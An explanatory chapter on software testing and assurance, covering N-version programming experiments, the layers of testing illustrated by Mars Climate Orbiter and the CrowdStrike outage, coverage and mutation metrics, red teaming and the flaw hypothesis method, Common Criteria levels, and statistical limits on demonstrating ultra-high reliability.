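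The best evidence on the dispute came from a NASA study that included people from both sides, among them Knight and Kelly (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Four universities produced 20 versions from a single specification, using a development method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to UCLA's. These versions did not fail independently either. Stricter development might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no controlled comparison to show it. All of these studies used students and small programs, so they can't show how often versions by professional teams would fail together.

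### What separation can and cannot catch

Voting still helped a great deal in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, the average failure rate fell from about 700 inputs in a million for one version to 40 in a million for three. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, the rate for three would have been about one in a million. In the NASA study, the rate fell from 6,000 in a million to 200. A project that can afford three versions may well find this worthwhile, as long as it doesn't promise a regulator the failure rate it gets by multiplying the versions' rates together. The same money might do more good if spent on testing or verification, but Knight and Leveson say only one of the university experiments had attempted that comparison.

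Ordinary testing may not remove the faults that matter most to a system that votes among versions. Knight and Leveson suggest that it catches one programmer's mistakes more easily than misconceptions that several programmers share. Leveson and Timothy Shimeall studied eight versions and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. Test writers may have difficulty with the same cases as the programmers.

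Separate implementations can expose an ambiguous specification, as the earlier project did for the missile program. If one team counts failed logins by account and another by internet address, their programs will sometimes disagree. During development, someone can raise the disagreement with the website's owners. But in a running system the voter selects the more common reading, and the owners may never learn that the specification was ambiguous unless someone checks the record of disagreements.

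Correct implementations of a clear but mistaken specification will not disagree. Three perfect implementations of the Lufthansa aircraft's wheel-pulse rule would have voted unanimously to keep reverse thrust off at Warsaw. Some researchers have also tried duplicating the specification. Knight and Leveson mention a nuclear-safety project in which C. V. Ramamoorthy and his colleagues had two specifications written independently and compared them mathematically before programming began. This can catch a mistake that appears in only one specification, but it would not have caught the false assumption about the wheels if both had contained it.

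## What does each layer of testing catch?

Most projects build only one version of a program and test it in the layers on the right arm of the V-model, from single units up to the whole system in its users' hands.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs one small piece of code, such as the routine that handles wrong passwords, and compares the result with that unit's specification. The programmer who wrote the code usually writes the tests. Each test takes milliseconds, so a programmer can run thousands after every change, and a failure narrows the search for the fault to a few dozen lines.

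Programmers often make mistakes at limits, so testers try boundary values, which are inputs at a limit and just to either side of it. Suppose an account has failures at 9:00, 9:02, 9:04 and 9:06. A fifth at 9:09:59 must lock the account, because the first is still less than ten minutes old. A fifth at 9:10:00 must not lock it. If the programmer deleted failures "more than ten minutes" old instead of "ten minutes or more", the account would lock at 9:10:00 and the second test would fail. Tests further from the limit, such as five failures in one minute or five spread over an hour, would miss this mistake, and would pass even if the window were twenty minutes long.

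Unit tests rarely reveal that the programmer has misread the specification. They also replace the rest of the system with simple stand-ins. For example, a test of the login routine passes it the time as a number, so the test won't show whether the real system supplies the right time.

### Integration tests and Mars Climate Orbiter

Integration tests run several units together. Developers or testers write them and check the results against the design, especially the interface specifications, which define what the units pass to one another.

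Suppose the website runs on two servers that share a database, and each server records attempts by its own clock. The second server's clock is two minutes fast. A stranger's first wrong password reaches the first server at 9:00, and three more follow. The fifth reaches the second server at 9:09, but that server records it as 9:11, calculates that the first failure is eleven minutes old, and leaves the account unlocked. Both servers are running the same correct routine, so no unit test would fail. An integration test could easily miss the fault too if both servers ran on one test machine and shared its clock. To catch it, a tester has to think of setting the clocks to different times, and an interface specification that stated which server's clock to use would at least draw attention to the issue.

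Even careful developers leave important details out of their interface documents. Shaw recounts how David Garlan and colleagues built a system in the 1990s from components designed for reuse. The components used mismatched message formats, and several were written as if they controlled the program's main loop. Their developers had documented them in good faith without realising that these features would matter to anyone else.

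The interface specification for Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost on 23 September 1999, was clear, but people did not follow it. The spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to take momentum out of its flywheels, and each firing changed its path slightly. A program on the ground calculated the effect of each firing and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to estimate the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

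Each error was small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and the errors added up over the nine-month journey. The last planned correction should have taken the spacecraft past Mars at a height of 226 kilometres. Calculations after the loss put the actual height at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80.

Both programs could have passed their unit tests if the first program's expected results were in pounds and the second program's test data were in newtons. In a later safety bulletin, NASA (2009) blames both the programmers and the testers for not using the interface specification properly, and adds that the board found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. Such a test would have run a thruster firing of known size through both programs and compared the predicted course change with the true one. Checking one number in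 the file by hand would also have exposed the error.

The navigators had other chances to find the mistake. Within about a week of starting to use the file in April 1999, they saw that its figures looked wrong, but they tried to resolve the problem by email instead of the formal reporting procedure. The spacecraft was also calculating its own velocity changes in the right units and sending them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake.

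### System and acceptance tests

System tests compare the whole system with its specification, and a separate team often writes them. For the login rule, a tester could work through the table of states on the real website, and disconnect the password store to check that the site times out after five seconds. System testing can also reveal that logins through the phone app use older code that never counts failures. Some teams, like those using Cleanroom, also choose test cases at random, matching how often they expect each kind of use to occur.

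A tester who works from the specification won't find what it leaves out. Suppose a customer locks herself out of her account and phones the company. The support staff can see that the account is locked but can't unlock it, because the table in the specification has no row for them. The website still meets its specification and has passed every test so far.

Acceptance tests could have revealed this problem before release. In these tests, the website's owners, or people acting for them, try the system on the tasks they need it for and judge it by their own needs. They would find the problem only if the trial included a locked-out customer and someone from the support desk. If the owners just watch the system tests again, they will accept the website and hear about the problem from customers.

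NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory found that its system and acceptance tests overlapped heavily. Developers tested each system against their own interpretation of the written requirements. People with experience of satellite operations then ran very similar tests to see whether the system could support the mission. In 1992 the laboratory replaced both with a single round of testing by an independent group with that operational experience, which started work as soon as the first part of the system was ready.

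Waligora and Coon, in *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*, compared nine projects that used the new arrangement with earlier ones. Testing fell from 41% of total effort to 31%, and the cost of each new line of code fell by 23%. Errors reported during development fell from 2.8 per thousand lines to 1.5. Waligora and Coon acknowledge that the drop in errors is hard to interpret, because the new testers may have missed some and it was too early to count failures in use. The laboratory dropped the developers' round of testing but kept the testers who knew how satellites are operated, so its savings don't show that testing can do without users' knowledge.

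### Regression tests and the CrowdStrike update

After a change, a team repeats earlier tests from all the other layers to see whether anything that used to work has broken. These regression tests check the software against behaviour the team has already accepted. They can't reveal a fault that was there from the start, or one in a new function that nobody has tested yet. If the owners give support staff an unlock button, the old tests will show whether five wrong passwords still lock an account, but not whether strangers can also press the button.

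Teams rerun these tests when the code changes, but a change in data can do just as much damage, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of its security program went through unit, integration, performance and stress tests. The company then installed them on its own machines, released them to early adopters, and finally offered them to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The configuration files that set which suspicious activity the program should look for had no staged release. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each file before it went out to customers.

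CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to code released that February, which introduced a new type of detection rule. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. Every test rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never needed a 21st value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers didn't use the field either, and they worked.

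On 19 July, a new file contained a rule with a specific criterion in the 21st field. The validator was also written to expect 21 values, so it approved the file. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value from its list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it.

An integration test with a specific value in each field would have exposed the mismatch in February. In July, loading the new file on a Windows machine and waiting for the first event it applied to would also have exposed it. Microsoft's certification tests couldn't have caught it, because they used the configuration files that were current when the program was certified. CrowdStrike now tests every field, runs each new rule before release, and releases data in stages.

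### How much of the code did the tests run?

Testers usually judge whether they have tested enough by code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Its several measures differ mainly in how thoroughly the tests must exercise each decision in the program.

Suppose the website's owners want an account to lock on the fifth wrong password, as before, and also at the next login attempt after their fraud staff have flagged it. The program then has a statement that locks the account if "(A and B) or C" is true, where A means that the password is wrong, B that four earlier failures count, and C that staff have flagged the account. Three conditions have eight combinations, but these four tests are enough to show that each condition matters:

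| Test | A: wrong password | B: four earlier failures count | C: flagged by staff | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Lock |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't lock |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't lock |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Lock |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. This is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. A tutorial on aviation software from NASA (2001) compares it with the other common measures, which work out as follows for this decision:

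| Measure | What the tests must do | Fewest tests | A wrong program that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 (test 1) | Always lock |
| Decision coverage | Make the decision come out both ways | 2 (tests 1 and 2) | Lock on every wrong password |
| Condition/decision coverage | Also give each condition both values | 2 (all yes, all no) | Lock if any one of A, B or C is true |
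| MC/DC | Show that each condition affects the outcome | 4 (tests 1 to 4) | Lock if "A and (B or C)" is true |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | 8 | None |

The wrong program in the MC/DC row has a misplaced bracket that would leave a flagged account open to anyone with the right password, yet it would pass all four tests. The tester could have replaced test 4 with one that enters the right password on a flagged account with four earlier failures. This test differs from test 2 only in C, so the new set would still achieve MC/DC, and it would catch the misplaced bracket. A coverage figure can't distinguish between the two sets.

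Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, the MC/DC minimum is 37 tests. Trying every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. NASA's tutorial cites a count of the decisions in five airborne systems from 1995. Most of the decisions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more.

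DO-178B, the standard that developers followed to get American approval for aviation software, required MC/DC only for software in the most critical category. The next category needed decision coverage, and the one after that needed statement coverage. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

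Under DO-178B, testers write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If some code never ran, they have to find out why. They may have overlooked a requirement, nobody may have written one down, or the code may do something nobody asked for. A tester who reads the untested lines and writes a test to run them will raise the coverage figure, but will probably take the expected result from the code as well.

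No measure of this kind can detect missing code. Tests could cover the whole login program without revealing that support staff can't unlock accounts. CrowdStrike's program didn't check the length of its list. The same function apparently read both the first 20 values and the 21st, so the company's tests may well have run every line.

### Do coverage and mutation scores predict how many faults tests find?

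A test that enters five wrong passwords and checks nothing afterwards has the same coverage as one that checks whether the account has locked. Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

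In the login routine, one mutant might change "10 minutes or more" to "more than 10 minutes". The boundary test at 9:10:00 kills it. Another might lock the account for 31 minutes instead of 30, and it will survive unless a test tries the correct password between 30 and 31 minutes after the lock begins. A surviving mutant often points to a specific missing test.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. For example, the routine empties its list of failures when it locks an account. A mutant that skips this step gives the same responses, because the old failures are too old to count by the time the lock ends. Somebody has to work out this equivalence by hand, and it may not last. If support staff later get an unlock button and unlock a customer after two minutes, the mutant could lock her out again at her next typing mistake.

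In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes used mutants as artificial faults to test whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will catch. Larger sets tend to cover more code and catch more faults, so a comparison that ignores size makes coverage look more informative than it is. According to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021), the correlation was only low to moderate when they compared sets with the same number of tests. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) adds that the type of coverage they used made little difference. Low coverage is still useful because it shows which code nobody has tested. The result mainly undermines treating a coverage target, such as 90%, as proof of good testing.

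Studies of real faults disagree about how closely test coverage is related to fault detection. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one large system and a strong one in another. It also reports that, across whole projects, coverage had no significant relation to the number of bugs found after release. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) found that statement coverage accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in defects. These last two results don't mean that the tests were useless, because developers may test their most difficult code most thoroughly, and difficult code also has more bugs.

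The evidence for mutation scores is somewhat better but also mixed. In the same review, Chekam and colleagues found that mutation was more closely related to fault detection than other measures, and that detection improved noticeably only at high levels of coverage. But Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, report that Papadakis and colleagues found the correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real bugs largely disappears among test sets of equal size.

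Zhao and colleagues repeated both studies with about 100,000 tests that language models had written for Java code with known bugs. Size mattered much less than in the earlier work. When the models wrote tests from correct code, to guard against later mistakes, coverage and mutation scores were useful for comparing models. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage was unreliable. Mutation testing didn't apply, because it requires tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails on it.

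Test sets with high coverage can also differ greatly in how well they detect faults. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the test sets written by language models had line coverage close to 100%, but their mutation scores varied widely. The correlation between the two was 0.11, and sets with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores.

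### The oracle problem

None of these measures helps a tester decide what the correct output is. Anyone with the table can work it out for the login rule, but it is much harder for a program that forecasts the weather or computes a spacecraft's path, because people wrote the program to get an answer they didn't have. This is called the oracle problem. An oracle, the means of judging whether output is correct, lets faults through if it is too lenient and rejects correct programs if it is too strict.

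A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how the outputs of two runs should be related, which is called a metamorphic relation. For example, moving a series of login attempts to another day, with the same gaps between them, should not change the responses. Suppose a tester enters wrong passwords at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 minutes. If the series starts at two in the afternoon, the account stays open. If it starts at 1:59 on the night the clocks go back, a server on local time records 1:59, 1:00, 1:01, 1:02 and 1:19. The routine depends on a clock that never goes backwards, so all four earlier failures still count, and the account locks. The results differ, so at least one must be wrong, and the tester has found the fault without calculating either. But comparing two ordinary days would not reveal that a program wrongly waits for six failures instead of five, because the results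 would match.

Property-based testing checks a general statement against many generated inputs. For example, a developer might state that an account never locks unless five wrong passwords have arrived in less than ten minutes. A tool then tries thousands of random series of attempts, and if one breaks the property, it usually looks for a shorter series that also breaks it. A program that never locks any account satisfies this property, so the developer must also state when an account has to lock. By then the developer has more or less written the rule a second time, perhaps with the same misreading. If the tool picks times at random to the millisecond, it will almost never produce a gap of exactly ten minutes, so the boundary tests are still necessary.

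Developers who are rewriting a program can use the older version as the oracle, running both on the same inputs and investigating every difference. Snapshot testing is a simpler form of this, in which a tool records a program's output once and reports any later change. Nobody has to work out the correct output in advance, but if the first recording was wrong, the tests will pass as long as the program repeats the mistake. The tool also reports intended changes, and a developer who has just redesigned a page and faces two hundred of them may approve them all without looking.

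## What does a red team find that tests miss?

A red team looks for ways a system can do harm, including harm that the specification allows. The login rule, for example, lets an outsider lock customers out. Someone with a list of 10,000 account names could keep nearly all of them locked with 50,000 wrong passwords every half hour, or about 28 a second. The website would pass all its tests during this attack, because it would be doing what its table of states requires. Fixing the problem requires changing the rule, so the red team has to take it to the website's owners.

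Testers choose some inputs and check that each gets the response the specification requires. A red team instead picks something that must never happen, such as a stranger reading a customer's orders, and looks for any way to make it happen. Irvine explains in *Security* that requirements describe what a system will do, while people concerned with security want to know what it will not do. A specification can include such a prohibition, but testing a sample of inputs is weak evidence that the system obeys it, because a single exception is enough to violate it.

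In Irvine's example, someone has secretly built an extra user name and password into a login program that together give full control of the system. If each has eight characters, there are about 10³⁸ possible pairs. A billion machines, each testing ten million pairs a second, would need more than 10,000 times the age of the universe to try them all. A red team can instead ask where someone would hide such a pair and read the code there, but even that may fail. Irvine mentions a team in the 1960s that hid something similar in an operating system and told its developers it was there, and they still couldn't find it.

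### The malicious user

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. A panel of specialists studied the problem, and the consultant James Anderson compiled their conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). They concluded that the main danger was a malicious user who was entitled to run programs on a computer and used them to take control of its operating system. Manufacturers had assumed, as a fact about the environment in Jackson's terms, that users meant well and any violations would be accidental. Their controls could therefore contain mistakes but not attacks.

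Groups that tried to break into these systems with permission were called tiger teams. They are now usually called red teams, a name companies also use for people who attack AI models. Every tiger team the panel knew of had broken in, but the panel doubted that their work was a good test of security. The results depended heavily on who was on the team, and if a team did fail, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure.

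Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who managed the panel's study, also took part in one of the best-known early evaluations. Between March 1972 and June 1973, he and Paul Karger examined Multics, a time-sharing system that the panel considered one of the best starting points for a secure design. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They concluded that Multics was not secure enough for open use by people with different clearances. But its design was much better than its competitors', and they thought a secure system could be built from it. This conclusion was more useful to the Air Force than a list of weaknesses, because it showed which system was worth improving.

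### The flaw hypothesis method

Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, called the techniques of the time "quite primitive". Testers mainly searched through a system's source material by hand. Clark Weissman and Richard Linde of System Development Corporation developed a more orderly approach, the flaw hypothesis method. Linde published an account of it in 1975. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes it as his own method and divides it into four stages.

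The team first studies the system's documents and code and lists possible flaws. Likely places to look include unclear parts of the design, ways around a control, and the habits of the people who run the system. On the website, a team member might notice that the table of states has no row for resetting a password by email, and suspect that the reset page allows unlimited guesses at the emailed code.

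The team then ranks its suspicions and checks them. *Flaw hypothesis methodology*, a glossary entry from the telecommunications standards body ATIS, bases the ranking on how likely the flaw is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit, and how much control it would give an attacker. Most of the checking happens on paper, which Weissman compares to thought experiments in physics. For the reset page, reading the code might be enough. Live tests take more effort, so teams mostly keep them for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing.

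If the suspicion is correct, the team looks for other flaws with the same cause. Perhaps the programmer put the counter in the login page, assuming customers would always prove their identity there. The phone app and the support desk's system might then have the same problem. Finally, the team recommends a repair, which may be a small correction or a redesign. In this case, it could propose a single counting routine that every way into an account must use.

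This method also gives the team a test oracle where the specification provides none. Each suspected flaw describes something the system might do that nobody specified, and the team can work out in advance what result would confirm it.

### Does fixing what a red team finds make a system secure?

Anderson's panel considered it futile to patch known faults in the systems of the day if the aim was to let people with different clearances share them. The panel supported this view with estimates of what various repairs would cost the owner of a system and what it would then cost someone to break in:

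| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | At least $100,000 |
| Redesigns and rewrites the system | $10 million | Attack blocked |

The panel was asking the Air Force to pay for research into redesigned systems, and the last row is a prediction. But the panel also described one real case, in which the user and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to it after a successful break-in. The repairs and testing took 10 to 15 person-years. A second team effort then broke in with less than one person-week of work. The panel did not identify the system or explain whether the second flaw was an old one or a result of the repairs, though either would be a bad sign for patching.

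Weissman promoted penetration testing, as this kind of authorised attack is called, but he agreed that finding and patching holes was a losing strategy, because the manufacturer has to fix every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one. He argued that a methodical team can do more with a flaw than patch it, because the flaw may reveal a mistaken assumption in the design.

The panel criticised a Honeywell operating system for such an assumption. The hardware normally confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without this check, even when acting for a user's program. The design therefore relied on 200,000 to 300,000 instructions having no exploitable mistakes, and that was too much code for anyone to analyse completely. Patching one mistake would still leave the design relying on all the other instructions being safe.

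The panel's alternative was to put access control into a mechanism, based on an idea called the reference monitor, that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program. The mechanism has to be:

- protected against tampering
- used every time, with no way around it
- small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The website's single counting routine would apply the second condition on a small scale. It would fix the reset page and any other page where a programmer had forgotten to count.

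Multicians, a history site about Multics, links one successful attack on the system to a hardware redesign that added automatic checks on the values programs passed to more privileged ones. *Thirty Years Later*, a 2002 retrospective by Karger and Schell, still argued that secure systems had to be restructured around a small, verifiable kernel and that attempts to add security to existing systems had been unsuccessful. Schell had been recommending such kernels for thirty years, so this was not a neutral assessment.

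The objection and the reply can both be true. Repairing every flaw on a red team's list gives the owner little reason to think that few others remain. But the list can still show that the design rests on a false assumption, if the team looks for causes and the owner is willing to pay for more than patches.

### Limits and reports

A red team could go on looking forever, so someone has to limit its work. Weissman's test plan settles four matters before the team starts:

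- **Goal.** On the website, this might be to get into a customer's account without her password, or to keep customers out of their own accounts.
- The target. The plan says which system the team will attack and where its boundary lies. Weissman wants testing to begin only after the system is under configuration control, so that everyone knows which version the findings apply to.
- Starting position. The team might begin as a stranger, a customer or a member of the support staff, with or without the source code.
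- Resources, including people, skills, equipment and time.

Any of these limits can hide a serious flaw. If the owners forbid the team to phone the support desk, the team won't discover that the staff reset passwords for any caller who sounds upset.

The stopping rule also affects what the results mean. A team that stops after its first successful break-in may convince sceptical managers that they have a problem, which Weissman lists as one use of penetration testing, but its report will be little help in planning repairs. A team that stops when its time runs out may have tried only the attacks at the top of its list. In American government evaluations, according to *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation for Trusted Systems*, the manufacturer did the functional testing and a separate evaluation team did any penetration testing. With limited time, that team sensibly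 tried the most critical and easily executed attacks first. The untried attacks were therefore mostly harder or less damaging, and a patient opponent might still attempt the hard ones.

A report of "no flaws found" is of little use unless it explains what the team tried. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes every flaw suspected by a team that broke into a large time-sharing system, whether or not the flaw turned out to be real. From the unconfirmed flaws, the system's owners could see which areas the team had checked, and a later team can question the earlier reasoning or start somewhere else.

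An owner could hire two red teams and compare their findings. If few findings overlap, a third team might find more. But a capture-recapture estimate of the remaining flaws would be as unreliable here as it is for design reviewers, because the teams may know the same published attacks, or one may specialise in networks and the other in fooling support staff. If a team stops after one break-in, the owner will also have few findings to compare.

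### How strong an attacker?

The US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, rated systems from C1 to A1 by how far people could trust them. To earn one of the three highest ratings, a system had to go through penetration testing without the evaluators finding a flaw. A weak team therefore made it easier for a product to pass.

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, deal with part of this problem by specifying how capable an attacker the product must resist. They define five levels of vulnerability analysis:

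| Level | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker's capability |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Searches public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also analyses the design documents | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also uses the source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Analyses this material methodically | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Does a more advanced methodical analysis | High |

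At every level the evaluator also tries attacks on the product. The standard calls the attacker's capability "attack potential". *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the factors for smartcards, which include the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product and access to it. An attack that takes specialists several months and requires confidential design documents needs much more attack potential than one an amateur can carry out in an afternoon from public instructions.

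The level also limits what evaluators must test. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), they need not test weaknesses that only an attacker more capable than the level assumes could exploit. They classify these as residual vulnerabilities, and the procedure usually leaves out attacks clearly two or more steps above the chosen level. A product can therefore be certified even though the evaluators know of a way to break it.

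This is reasonable if buyers understand what the level means and have correctly judged who might attack them. But an attack can become easier after certification. If someone publishes the method or sells a tool that automates it, the attack takes less time and expertise, and an amateur may be able to exploit a weakness that once required a highly capable attacker. The product and its specification haven't changed, so a team that retests only when one of them changes would have no reason to look again.

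The 2022 revision of the standard also distinguishes attacking a product from checking it against a specification. An ISO/IEC technical report on the changes (2022) describes two main approaches to evaluation, attack-based and specification-based. For the login rule, a specification-based evaluator could confirm that five wrong passwords lock an account for exactly thirty minutes. An attack-based evaluator would have reason to ask whether someone might enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock another user out.

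## How much confidence do passed tests and proofs justify?

Passed tests can support an estimate of a program's failure rate, but only if testers draw the test inputs at random from those the program will meet in use. A red team chooses its attacks by judgement, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from a report that it found no flaws.

### Testing by expected use

Cleanroom's test teams called this statistical usage testing. It starts with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. Testers can build one from the logs of an earlier version or by questioning users, as the Maryland researchers did for their random mail sessions.

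Linger illustrates the next step with a program that has four commands. Users update a record 32% of the time, delete one 14%, query 46% and print 8%. The tester assigns the numbers 0 to 31 to "update", 32 to 45 to "delete", 46 to 91 to "query" and 92 to 99 to "print", then draws random numbers. The draw 29, 11, 47, 52, 26, 94 gives the test "update, update, query, query, update, print". The tester runs many such tests and checks each result against the specification. The share that fail is an estimate of how often the program will fail for users.

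Tests drawn this way tend to find the most frequent failures first. Linger cites an analysis of large systems in which under 3% of the errors caused nearly two-thirds of the reported failures, so fixing those errors helps users most. Rarely used code gets few tests, so testers can draw a separate sample of tests for a function such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, using a distribution specific to that function.

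Linger's simplified example treats each command as independent of the one before, but people don't behave like that. A customer who has just entered a wrong password may have forgotten it, so she is more likely than others to get the next one wrong. A Markov model of use allows for this by giving the probability of each next step from each state. Suppose the website's logs show the following:

| State of the visit | Right password next | Wrong password next | Gives up |
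|---|---|---|---|
| Just arrived | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Just entered a wrong password | 60% | 30% | 10% |

To generate a test, a tool starts in the first row, picks a step at random, moves to the resulting state and repeats until the visit ends. The first password has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each attempt after a wrong one has a 30% chance, so the chance that a visit begins with five wrong passwords is 0.1 × 0.3⁴, or about one in 1,200. If every attempt had the same 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of five in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and random tests would hardly ever reach the lock.

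Realistic usage probabilities are hard to get. In *Statistical Usage Testing at Different Levels of Testing*, Kaur, Khatri and colleagues built Markov models of a student records program and gave every possible next step from a state the same probability. They found an error that occurs when someone tries an operation before entering any data. But a failure rate measured with such a model would apply only to users who pick commands at random.

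### How many passes are enough?

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs in its profile. It passes one random test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough tests that a program as bad as *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

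*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, the exact formula gives 2,995 tests without a failure for 95% confidence and 4,603 for 99%.

The 95% describes how reliably the test procedure catches bad programs. If a program fails on one input in a thousand or more, at least 95% of such test campaigns would reveal a failure. This doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because if nearly all the programs a company tests are bad, many of those that pass will be bad programs that happened not to fail during testing.

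The calculation also depends on four assumptions:

- The oracle recognises every failure. If it misses half of them at random, 2,995 passes support a claim of only two failures in a thousand. If it contains the same misreading of the specification as the code, the passes reveal nothing about the failures that result.
- The profile matches real use. A profile based on customers' visits contains few strangers guessing passwords, and guessers change their methods when the old ones stop working.
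- The tests are independent draws. Three thousand small variations on one visit are worth far fewer than 3,000 tests.
- The program and its surroundings stay the same. If testers restart the server before every test, they won't see a failure that occurs only after a month of continuous running.

Testers have to reproduce the real environment, sample the profile accurately, and show that nothing accumulates inside the system over time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider these conditions very demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand.

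The last assumption no longer holds once a programmer repairs the program. Suppose test 2,000 fails and the programmer fixes the fault. The 1,999 passes were evidence about the old program, and the repair may have introduced a new fault, so strictly the count restarts at zero. Testers could instead decide beforehand to allow one failure and leave the program unchanged, but they would then need about 4,740 tests to make the same claim.

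Starting again seems wasteful, since most repairs improve a program. Reliability growth models therefore use the whole history of failures and repairs to estimate the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how slowly this pays off for a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
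|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, the testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest are harder to find and less worth fixing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or that the effects of bad repairs average out, but in a safety-critical system a single bad repair could do unlimited harm.

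### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers can count hours instead of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*), so testers need about 3/λ failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, they need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand.

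This limit comes from civil aviation, where regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all the aircraft of a type. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the figure isn't excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The rule exempted software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini argue is unreasonable when engineers measure every other risk.

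In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test. They used the example of a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight.

Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a program received one input a month and testers could try ten a second, the expected time to the first failure would be 16 days. A flight control system already receives about ten inputs a second in use, so there is little to speed up.

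Butler and Finelli also extrapolated a reliability growth model from an experimental program. Its failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

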